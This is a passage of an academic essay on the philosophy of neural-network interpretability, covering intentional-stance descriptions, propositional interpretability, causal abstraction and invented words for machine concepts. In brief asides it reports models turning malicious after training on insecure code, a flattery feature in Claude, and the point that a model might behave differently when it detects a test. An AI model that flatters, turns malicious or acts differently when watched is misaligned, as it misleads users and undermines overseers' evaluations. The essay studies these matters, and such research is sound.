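Features could do as well as the psychological condition. Naming one feature in a dictionary of 16 million takes 24 bits, so three features that picked out the same 70 texts would take only 72 bits. If there were 20 ways of asking for a wrong answer, each with its own feature, naming the features would take 480 bits, which is more than they would save. But with ten times as many texts, and exceptions in the same proportions, the features would save about 3,200 bits, far more than the 480 needed to name them. The psychological condition has a lasting advantage only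 if new texts keep bringing new ways of asking, each with a new feature.

This comparison leaves out the length of an explanation of what "wants a wrong answer" means. The phrase is short for people, who already know how to recognise such requests, but a program that recognised them would be long. A later proposal by Martínez and a co-author derives a test for real patterns from *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data given certain other information. By that measure, a psychological rule could be short for a human reader and long for a computer, while a rule about numbered features is short only for somebody who already has the dictionary.

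### Shorter but not exact

Dennett's main example comes from the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are on or off and follows one rule without exceptions. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off.

A glider is a group of five cells that reappears after four steps in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. A rule about gliders is much easier to use than the rule about cells, but it needs the proviso that nothing gets in the way, because stray cells can destroy a glider.

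In principle, gliders and other such groups of cells could form a computer that plays chess. It would be enormous. One design for a general-purpose computer that can also copy itself needs about 10 trillion cells. Someone could predict the machine's next move by computing the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. Or they could interpret certain groups of cells as chess moves, assume that the machine is trying to win, and look for a good move.

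Researchers are in a similar position with a neural network, since they have the exact rule but find it unusable. But the psychological prediction about chess fails if the machine plays badly or if debris breaks it. Dennett accepted that predictions from physics are better than predictions from beliefs and goals, though they usually take too much computation to be practical. A psychological theory of a network might cover many cases in a few words, including cases nobody has examined, but given these limits it would not turn a rough rule about features into a strict law.

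More than one psychological theory might predict the same behaviour equally well. Dennett imagined two people who attribute somewhat different beliefs to the same woman. Both usually predict her actions correctly, but they sometimes disagree, and each treats their own failures as noise. He thought it possible that neither would ever become the better predictor, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right. Two researchers could be in this position if one said that a chatbot wants to please its users and the other said that it wants to avoid arguments.

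Fodor thought beliefs were real only if they corresponded to structures in the head. He held that an orderly process inside a person produces the pattern in their behaviour, and that noise partly hides it. Dennett replied that order can also arise without a hidden plan. He made one picture by scattering black dots more densely in some places than in others, then repeatedly choosing a small window at random and giving all the dots in it the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step specified edges. Natural selection has likewise given birds wings that suit the laws of aerodynamics, although birds contain no statement of those laws. Training could have given a network a consistent policy on refusals without putting a statement of that policy in the network.

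### From concepts to beliefs and goals

The psychological view is compatible with studying a network's internals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should use a system's internal workings to find out what it believes and wants. He distinguishes this propositional interpretability from *conceptual* interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using. Most work on feature dictionaries provides conceptual interpretability.

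Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough, for two reasons. First, a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine into a proposition. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Second, even if researchers knew the proposition, they would still need to know whether the model believes it, is supposing it for the sake of argument or wants to bring it about.

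Chalmers proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, in which one system would record another's propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be infinite, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. So the log would cover only the most important attitudes, or only those active at the time.

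To write such a log, researchers would need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal with a certain content. Nobody has a complete theory yet, but Chalmers says most existing ones rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it is reliably active when cats are present. A system uses the state to represent cats if the state leads to behaviour directed at cats. Theories based on information work better for perception than for abstract ideas such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

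Current methods give researchers parts of a log. Chalmers discusses work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) on texts about where people live. If a text places Greg in Italy and Maria in France, the features for all four names may be active, and a list of those features won't show who lives in which country. Feng and colleagues found that a model marks the pairs in a separate "binding" subspace, where the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" share a value. Probes that read this subspace could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Here the missing condition concerned the geometry of the activations, and researchers could state it without attributing beliefs to the model.

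It is less clear how to find attitudes in a feature dictionary. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that a system can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery, just as a person can. The feature might correspond to a goal, a concept or merely a tendency, and we can't tell which from its label. The same dictionary had features for just over half of London's 32 boroughs. Inferring that a larger dictionary would contain the others assumes that a model can know about a borough only by having a feature for it, which defenders of tacit representation deny.

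Chalmers tries to make his project independent of the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. He calls such states *generalised* propositional attitudes. He doesn't claim that they give the best explanation of everything a system does. An account of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but an account in terms of goals can be easier to understand and can cover cases that the first would treat separately.

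### Putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, draft of May 2026) think that researchers who look for beliefs inside a model are wrong to start with its internal states. They describe the usual method as finding an internal state and comparing it with a list of what beliefs do. By this method, a state counts as a belief if it is mostly accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, works across different subjects and guides what the system does.

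Their main objection is that states other than belief can meet these conditions. A lawyer may *accept* that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other claims and may be true. But she would drop it at home, or if the practical stakes changed, whereas a belief should stay the same from one setting to another and respond to evidence. To tell the two apart, someone has to vary the setting, the stakes and the evidence and see whether the state changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can make this distinction.

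Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When a language model writes rhyming verse, features for a planned rhyme word can be active well before the end of the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that these amount to human-like intentions, partly because words the model hasn't chosen continue to influence what it writes, so it doesn't seem fully committed. They reply that people also choose one plan while keeping another open as a fallback. The internal evidence fits both a weak commitment and a flexible one, and only behaviour in a wider range of situations could show which it is.

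They follow John Krakauer and colleagues, who made the same complaint about neuroscience in 2017. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, which they adjust when they meet another fish so that the two fields don't interfere. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They then watched fish hunt and learned that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals in the laboratory, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

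For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. They cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and let them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The researchers found, without examining any activations, that many of the models' stated views shifted after they debated the question or read about it, and that their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede say the result would be useful even if the models had no beliefs at all.

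That independence from the model's internals is also a weakness. The study shows that long contexts can change what a model says, but not which part of the context caused the change or whether the next model will respond the same way. Friedman and Duede accept that conclusions from one setting may not carry over to another, and think slow progress is appropriate. They also note that a model might behave differently if it detects a test. Varying the tests helps only if the model fails to detect some of them, so evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable here.

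Friedman and Duede disagree with Chalmers less than it seems, because the behavioural evidence they want is among the evidence he would use. He wants to work out a system's attitudes from its algorithm, its activations and its environment, and he includes what the system would do under different conditions. Friedman and Duede also allow that mechanistic work may produce important results, though they doubt it will provide even the largest part of the explanation.

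They would disagree about two models that had behaved alike in every test so far but worked differently inside. Chalmers could count the internal difference as evidence that one model believes what the other only accepts. Friedman and Duede would look for a situation in which the two behave differently. If there were none, Dennett's test would give no reason to prefer one description to the other.

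### Whether the cognitive term adds predictions

No description can predict a model's next word better than the weights do, so it is more useful to compare cognitive terms with the rules about features that researchers actually have. A cognitive term adds something if it leads researchers to correctly predict a result that those rules don't cover.

One such term is *global workspace*. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the mind consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied this idea to language models.

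Calling part of a network a workspace should commit researchers to more predictions than listing its active features does. If "Texas" is in the workspace, the model should be able to use it for many purposes, such as naming the state, translating its name or counting its letters. Replacing it with "California" should change all of these answers. If the workspace is small, adding other items should eventually push "Texas" out. Researchers who had only a rule about Texas and state capitals would have no reason to expect any of this, though they could add a condition for each use after discovering it. If the predictions failed, the word "workspace" would add nothing to a description of the activations.

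Other researchers explain a chatbot's behaviour by the character, or *persona*, that it plays. A language model first learns to continue text by all kinds of writers, and further training then makes it write as a helpful assistant. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

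The rule "training on insecure code makes a model malicious" therefore has an exception, which the persona account explains. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who supplies it for a security class probably isn't. The account also predicts that training a model to give bad medical advice would have a similar effect, unless the user has asked for examples of bad advice.

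But features may also express the same rule. Researchers at OpenAI compared a model's features before and after this kind of training and found several that seemed to correspond to personas. One, which they labelled a "toxic persona", controlled the malicious answers most strongly. If that feature also predicted the exceptions, the finding would be homonomic, and the psychological term would have helped researchers find the condition but would not be needed to state it.

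Cognitive terms can also add false predictions. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also gave related answers, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so it would be natural to say that its beliefs had changed. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could also name it when given a text that says Rome has a tower and leaves the name blank, but other researchers found that the model didn't supply "Eiffel Tower". A narrower rule about what the model says after the words "Eiffel Tower" would have led to fewer predictions, and a larger share of them would have been correct.

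### Whether networks have anything for beliefs to be

*Eliminativism* is the philosophical view that words such as "belief" belong to a mistaken theory and that science will do without them. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a version of the argument specifically about neural networks.

They started from the everyday assumption that beliefs are separate. A person can acquire or lose one belief while keeping most of the others. And if she has two beliefs that would each explain an action, one may cause it while the other plays no part. Suppose Alice believes that she can send email from her office and that she can speak to her assistant there. She might have reason to do both, but on a given day she might go to the office only because of the email.

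Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. They then trained another network on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The second network's weights differed from the first's throughout, and no identifiable part of it held the extra fact. Every judgement also used the same set of weights, so it made little sense to ask which stored fact had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

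One reply is that they looked for separate states at the wrong level. Individual weights and neurons look just as tangled in today's language models, yet researchers have found directions in activation space that they can change one at a time. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the capital that Claude 3.5 Haiku named. This shows that some *concepts* in a large network are fairly separate. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, which is the closer test for beliefs, the change affected many related answers but not all the ones it should have.

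Dennett would reject the demand for separate states. He thought that we use statements about beliefs to measure a complicated set of dispositions indirectly, and that beliefs seem distinct partly because we report them in separate words and sentences. On this account, Alice can have the two beliefs even if they don't correspond to separate parts of her brain.

Dennett also had an answer to the worry about causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing what the sign means affects the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters, and Dennett holds that finding such a difference is finding a cause. Suppose Alice went to the office. If she would have stayed at home had her home computer been working, but would still have gone had her assistant been away, then she went because of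 her email. Researchers can make such comparisons far more easily for a language model than for a person, because they can run the model again with one thing in the prompt changed.

Paul Churchland defended eliminativism on different grounds. He agreed that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour remarkably well, but expected neuroscience to find a better pattern that would replace it. Dennett replied that a more detailed description will always predict more eventually, but that people will switch to it only if it is also practical to use. For neural networks, features are an obvious candidate for Churchland's better pattern. But at present, an attribution graph for one short prompt can have hundreds of nodes even after pruning, while anyone can predict roughly what a chatbot will say by assuming that it is trying to answer the question.

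## The view that the vocabulary is chosen to suit the purpose

On a fourth view, a network has no single right vocabulary. Features, weights, shapes and beliefs are all ways to describe the same computation, and researchers should use whichever helps with the task. A rule can then be precise enough for one purpose and too rough for another.

Williams and colleagues defend a version of this view, which philosophers of science call *explanatory pluralism*. Biologists find mechanisms at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. A firing neuron is a simple part for somebody studying a brain circuit, but for somebody studying the cell, the firing involves many channels that open and close. Williams and colleagues think that researchers who look for a network's "true" features assume without argument that it has exactly one natural set of parts. They would judge a set of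 parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

### Eggs and cubes

Suppose a network has learned to name the objects in pictures, calling blue eggs "bleggs", red eggs "reggs", blue cubes "blubes" and red cubes "rubes". Researchers who have recorded one layer's activations for twenty pictures could describe that layer in at least three ways.

| Features | Rule | Prediction for a new picture |
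|---|---|---|
| Two properties, colour and shape | Work out the name from the colour and the shape | Covers any mixture of the known colours and shapes |
| Four objects | Give the name that belongs to the active object feature | Covers new pictures of the same four kinds |
| Twenty memorised cases | Give the answer recorded for this picture | None |

All three can be correct for the twenty pictures. To see why, suppose the layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A blue egg then produces the activation (1,1), which we can describe as "blue" plus "egg" or as a single "blegg" feature that points in the direction (1,1).

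The descriptions generalise differently. Suppose none of the twenty pictures showed a red cube. The property description still predicts that a red cube will produce (−1,−1) and the answer "rube", as long as later layers use colour and shape separately. The object description then has only three features, so it predicts nothing about red cubes. But the property description's prediction could be wrong if the network had learned bleggs, reggs and blubes as three unrelated things.

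The most useful description depends on the task. Someone who wants the network to treat every blue object as red needs the colour feature. A tester may prefer the four objects, because if the network treats all blue eggs alike, the tester can check a few pictures of each kind instead of thousands. Programmers test software in much the same way, by dividing possible inputs into classes that the program should handle alike. Sometimes the best description is a list of memorised cases. No rule leads from a celebrity's name to a date of birth, so a model that gives such dates correctly has probably memorised them one by one.

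Sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which favours object features such as "blegg" even if the rest of the network uses colour and shape. If the dictionary has separate directions for "blue" and "egg", each of length 1, the autoencoder describes (1,1) with two strengths that add up to 2. With a single "blegg" direction of length 1, it needs a strength of only 1.41.

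The choice of features also affects which rules have exceptions. Suppose a furry surface makes the answer "blegg" more likely, and the network classifies one very furry red egg as a blegg. The rule "blue eggs are bleggs and red eggs are reggs" now has an exception, which researchers can repair by adding a feature for fur. With object features, the rule "if the blegg feature is strongest, the answer is 'blegg'" may have no exception, because fur strengthens the blegg feature too. But that feature's label, "blue egg", is wrong for the furry red egg, so the exception is now in the label instead of the rule.

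The freedom to choose a vocabulary raises the question of what would make a description false. If any grouping of activations were acceptable, researchers could call every description useful for something.

### Causal abstraction

The main formal answer is *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and a simpler one, such as a short algorithm. The simpler model must correctly predict the effects of interventions on the detailed one, not just give the same answers. *Causal Abstraction* uses this relation to compare many tools of interpretability research, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations).

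A network that adds three numbers might compute (a + b) + c, with an intermediate sum S = a + b. Testing this hypothesis takes three steps.

Researchers first propose a map from the network's states to the variables in the algorithm. Suppose the middle layer has two neurons with the values

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c,

and the network's output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. Neither neuron holds S by itself, but the combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S, and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals c. The map therefore treats a whole set of activations as one value of S. For example, 1 + 4 + 10 produces (−5,10) and 1 + 4 + 0 produces (3,4), and both count as S = 5.

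Next, they swap a value between two inputs, which is called an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input but give S the value it has on another:

| | a, b, c | S | h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 4, 10 | 5 | −5, 10 | 15 |
| Second input | 7, 8, 5 | 15 | 5, 15 | 20 |
| First input with S from the second | – | 15 | 1, 18 | 25 |

Finally, they compare the result with the algorithm's prediction, 15 + 10 = 25, and the two agree. If they had swapped the second neuron instead of S, the activation would have been (−5,15) and the output 22 rather than the predicted 25. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of correct predictions over many pairs of inputs.

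This network doesn't fit the rival hypothesis a + (b + c) at the same layer. The inputs 1, 4, 10 and 2, 3, 10 both produce the activation (−5,10), but b + c is 14 in the first case and 13 in the second, so no map could recover b + c from that activation. A choice of vocabulary can therefore be wrong whatever the researcher's purpose.

But some networks fit both hypotheses. Suppose the middle layer holds a, b and c in three neurons, and the output neuron adds them up in one step. Replacing a + b in the first input with its value in the second gives 15 + 10 = 25, as (a + b) + c predicts. Replacing b + c gives 1 + 13 = 14, as a + (b + c) predicts. Both algorithms pass, and the only reason to prefer one would be what somebody wants to do with it. Pluralists can easily accept this result, but it is more awkward for anyone who wants to discover the one algorithm that a network uses.

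Interchange interventions can also help show what a network represents. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation. The pattern must carry information about something, the information must affect what the system does in a way relevant to the task, and the system must be able to get it wrong. Swapping S tests the second condition, which a probe does not test. After the swap, the network acts as if a + b were 15 when it is 5, which also shows what an error would look like.

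### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction as part of the answer. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" holds that a system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after researchers have redescribed the system using new variables.

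The redescription matters because trained networks rarely keep one variable in one group of neurons. Psychologists use a task in which somebody sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this task and couldn't find the results for the two pairs in separate groups of neurons. They found them after rotating the activation space, as in the addition example, where S lies along a direction between the two neurons.

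On this account, an internal pattern gets much of its meaning from its role in the algorithm. Suppose swapping a pattern changes the network's answers exactly as changing the algorithm's value for "the objects in the second pair match" would. Then the pattern represents whether those objects match, at least for this task. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether representation requires more than this.

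They also describe a test case for how much redescription we should allow. Suppose a system looks up the final answer in a table that lists every combination of four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. The record and the final answer together show whether the second pair matches, so a suitable map can find both intermediate results in the system. To imitate the intervention "count the first pair as a match", researchers have to set the record to "match" and replace the whole table with a rule that checks only the second pair. The output then changes as it would in the three-step algorithm.

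Formally, the three-step algorithm is an abstraction of this system. But many people would say the system looks up its answers without comparing anything. The intervention also seems to install part of the algorithm it was supposed to reveal.

### Almost any algorithm fits almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this worry into a theorem. If researchers may use any map at all between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, as long as it is reversible, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

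- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at each layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and has its parts in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit;
- the network gives the right answers.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron addition network because the network's middle layer loses information and can't distinguish 1 + 4 from 2 + 3. Sutter and colleagues think real language models mostly preserve such information. They prove that a transformer almost certainly preserves it before training, if rounding is ignored.

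The theorem is easier to understand if we think of the map as a second computer that runs the algorithm in place of the network. The map can recover the whole input from an activation, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and output an activation that makes the network produce the required answer.

Researchers have found such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name comes first or second in the pair. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models of four sizes, using a reversible neural network as the map.

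Interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even for untrained models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been using the algorithm. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest models, which failed the task even after full training, though it fitted them less well than it fitted the untrained ones.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the matching-pairs experiment. When they used rotations as maps, the intermediate results were hard to find in the network's third layer, which suggested that the comparisons happen earlier. With more powerful maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. A different algorithm, which copies the first object and leaves all the computation for later, fitted only about half the time with any map. They suspect that even their more powerful maps were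 too small for it.

This is the most serious objection to the view that researchers choose the vocabulary. Choosing among a few good descriptions is harmless, but if every description fits, we learn nothing about the network from finding that one does. The made-to-order feature had the same problem, except that the map now contains the list of exceptions.

Geiger and colleagues see something positive in the theorem because it shows how to control a network through familiar concepts. In principle, one can find an intervention that changes "the objects match" to "the objects don't match" and leaves everything else alone. If control is the only goal, it may not matter that the fit comes mostly from the map rather than the network. But a description that fits an untrained network equally well can't explain what training achieved.

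### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps, especially linear ones such as rotations. A linear map can pick out directions and add them up, but it can't recover a sentence and analyse its grammar. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps failed on the untrained language models, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that the model stores the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this inference formally. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even this map may have learned part of the task.

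Restricting the map to a linear one also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the map will miss any variable stored another way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length. Several symbols could share a line, with very different lengths. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though weekdays, which are stored in a circle, show that some variables need more than one direction.

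*Parasite Features* (2026) gives reason to doubt that linearity is enough. It reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into something that looks like the variable researchers are trying to find. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations avoided some of these mistakes but failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks. The paper recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and checking that the apparent causal path is real.

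Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property for itself instead of finding it in the activations. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, or penalising it for the length of its description. Both ideas can be applied to maps. Under a length test, a map that contains a whole algorithm would score worse than one that rotates two axes, even if its predictions were slightly better. But researchers would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer map, and Sutter and colleagues think nobody has a principled way to do this.

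### Asking for success on new cases

The other reply is to judge a description by its predictions about inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. They had apparently fitted the map to those particular names rather than found a general variable for who gives something to whom.

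The value of testing on new cases depends on how different they are. The same maps did well on new sentences that used familiar names, so an ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same data, wouldn't have revealed the problem. A good test should change something that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their answer. Suppose a child can do the matching-pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she really compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to do it with upward and downward arrows that she can tell apart. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only for shapes and faces. The system with a table has no entries for arrows, so the three-step algorithm wrongly predicts its behaviour on them, even though the algorithm passed every test on the original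 objects.

There is some evidence that this works for language models. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find variables inside models, then used these to predict whether the models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lay between two others, and the researchers altered it by changing the currency. The variables helped predict success in cases where other methods could fail.

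Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that passing the causal test is sufficient for carrying out the algorithm if someone is interested only in a fixed set of inputs. It isn't sufficient for someone who wants to know what a model will do next month. The purpose therefore determines which test a description has to pass, but not whether it passes, which makes the view more demanding than it first appears. Someone may choose the four-object description of eggs and cubes, but they are still mistaken if the network treats furry and smooth bleggs differently.

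### How well labels predict features

Besides choosing a set of variables, researchers have to name them, and the names can be misleading even if the set passes every test.

A label is accurate if somebody who knows only the label can predict when the feature is active. Suppose a feature labelled "France" is active in 200 out of 10,000 passages. A reader given only the label predicts that the feature is active in 250 passages and is right about 150 of them. The label's *precision*, the share of predictions that are correct, is 60%. Its *recall*, the share of active passages that the reader finds, is 75%. Researchers can easily miss both kinds of error if they look only at the passages where the feature is strongest, which are usually the ones they used to write the label.

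In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They checked whether each neuron was active for everything its label described and for nothing else. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether they had the causal effects their labels implied. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no sign of the implied effects. These were single neurons, which are often polysemantic, so the result doesn't show that labels for dictionary features are equally bad.

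A label can also work well for one purpose and badly for another. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that labels based on the texts that activate a feature often fail to describe how the feature affects the output. Labels based on the words the feature makes more probable described its effects better, and a combination of the two did best overall. For example, a feature might be active after "Eiffel" and make "Tower" more likely. Somebody searching for texts would find "mentions of Eiffel" the more useful label, while somebody who wants to change the output would find "say 'Tower'" more useful.

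Researchers can often fix an inaccurate label by making it longer, as in "France, but not French food, and also Quebec". But if the network groups things in a way that people don't, the label may grow into a list of cases that is no easier to use than the feature's number.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words instead. Their premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently. Their best example is from chess, where Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players didn't have and taught them to four grandmasters. People could learn the concepts, and a word for each would have made the lessons easier to discuss.

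New words could also keep researchers from reading too much into their findings. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new name, such as sentimentₘ with an "m" for machine, would remind everyone that the two may differ in ways nobody has examined.

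Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely agree with the objection that a long enough description in ordinary English can express any concept, but they point out that describing a house each time would be awkward compared with using the word. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They respond to those who want a complete map of a network's circuits by noting that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand it well. These arguments concern convenience and communication, and they don't imply that a new word makes an inexact rule exact.

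The three researchers tried the idea on Gemma, an open language model from Google. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the network. All other weights stayed the same, so the model behaves as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word. Each training prompt contained the new word and came with two replies, one that showed the intended meaning and one that didn't. Training changed the embedding to make the first reply more likely and the second less likely.

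One new word meant, roughly, "really obey this length limit". When the researchers asked in ordinary English for replies of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, none of the model's replies to their test questions had the right length. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word, many more replies did.

Another word meant "different from your earlier answers". In a test of it, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance, or 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, of finding the number within ten guesses. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. With it, Gemma's guesses were much more varied and its chances greatly improved.

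In both experiments, people taught the model a human concept. A third experiment tried to learn a concept from the model, which matters more for interpretability. The researchers had Gemma score its own replies out of five, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The word should therefore mean "good, by Gemma's standards". Replies to prompts that asked for something "extremely" good scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. One request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and refusals were often the replies that Gemma rated lowest. These results hint at Gemma's standards, but the difference in scores is modest, partly because the model gave most replies a 4.

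### Asking the model what a word means

If a new word stands for a machine concept, people still have to find out what it means, and one way is to ask the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words in a later version of Gemma, for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers. They then asked the model for descriptions and synonyms of the words, although it had never seen them defined.

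Because a model's account of itself may be invented, they tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. They measured how far it moved the model's replies from their usual character towards that of the training examples:

score = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour)

A score of 100% means that the replies matched the examples, and a higher score means that they went further.

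| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence replies | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Although the model had learned the words only from examples, long descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words themselves. But the description of the word for frequent use of "like" failed to reproduce most of that word's effect, and single synonyms generally worked poorly. So existing English was often adequate if the description could be long.

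In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the word for one-sentence replies. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it has this meaning for the models but not for people.

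This shows a limit of plug-in evaluation as a test of understanding. "Lack" passes as a way to control the model, but a person who read it as a label probably wouldn't expect short recipes. A description can therefore have accurate effects on a model and still be useless to a person as an explanation. Researchers who want both would also have to check whether people can use the description to predict the model's replies.

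### Whether a new word adds a feature

"Sentimentₘ" only renames a neuron that researchers had already found, so it neither extends the feature vocabulary nor belongs to a different one. A rule about that neuron has the same exceptions under either name. The new label is still better, because using it doesn't commit researchers to a claim about human sentiment that might be false.

The trained words are harder to classify. Each word's embedding is a direction in the model's input space, so it resembles a feature. But ordinary text never contains the word, so this direction isn't a pattern the network normally uses. The word works by changing activations in later layers, and it may or may not be possible to describe those changes with a few existing features.

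Researchers could test whether the word for short replies is shorthand for a combination of features by running the model on the same prompts with and without the word and comparing the active features. Suppose three features account for the difference, so that switching them on without the word makes replies equally short, and switching them off cancels the word's effect. The word would then be shorthand for those three features, and any finding that used it could be restated in the feature vocabulary, which would make the finding homonomic in Davidson's terms.

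But suppose the word worked through one set of features for recipes, another for legal questions, a third for poems, and a new set for each new subject. No finite list of features could then replace the word, as with "pretending" in the party game. The finding would be heteronomic, even though its key term came from training a list of numbers inside the model.

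## Whether a network has one set of features

A researcher who repairs a rule by adding "unless the wartime feature is active" usually takes that feature from a dictionary. If the network has one set of features and dictionaries approximate it, the new condition is a claim about the network. But if a second dictionary reproduces the activations equally well and has no wartime feature, it is unclear whether the condition describes the network or only the first dictionary.

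The strong feature hypothesis suggests that a network has one set of features, so good dictionaries should converge on it. People who think that shapes or mechanisms are the right units would expect different dictionaries to divide those shapes differently. Pluralists would expect several good dictionaries, each suited to different tasks. The question matters least to the psychological view, because a tacit goal has no feature of its own in any dictionary.

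### Larger and smaller dictionaries

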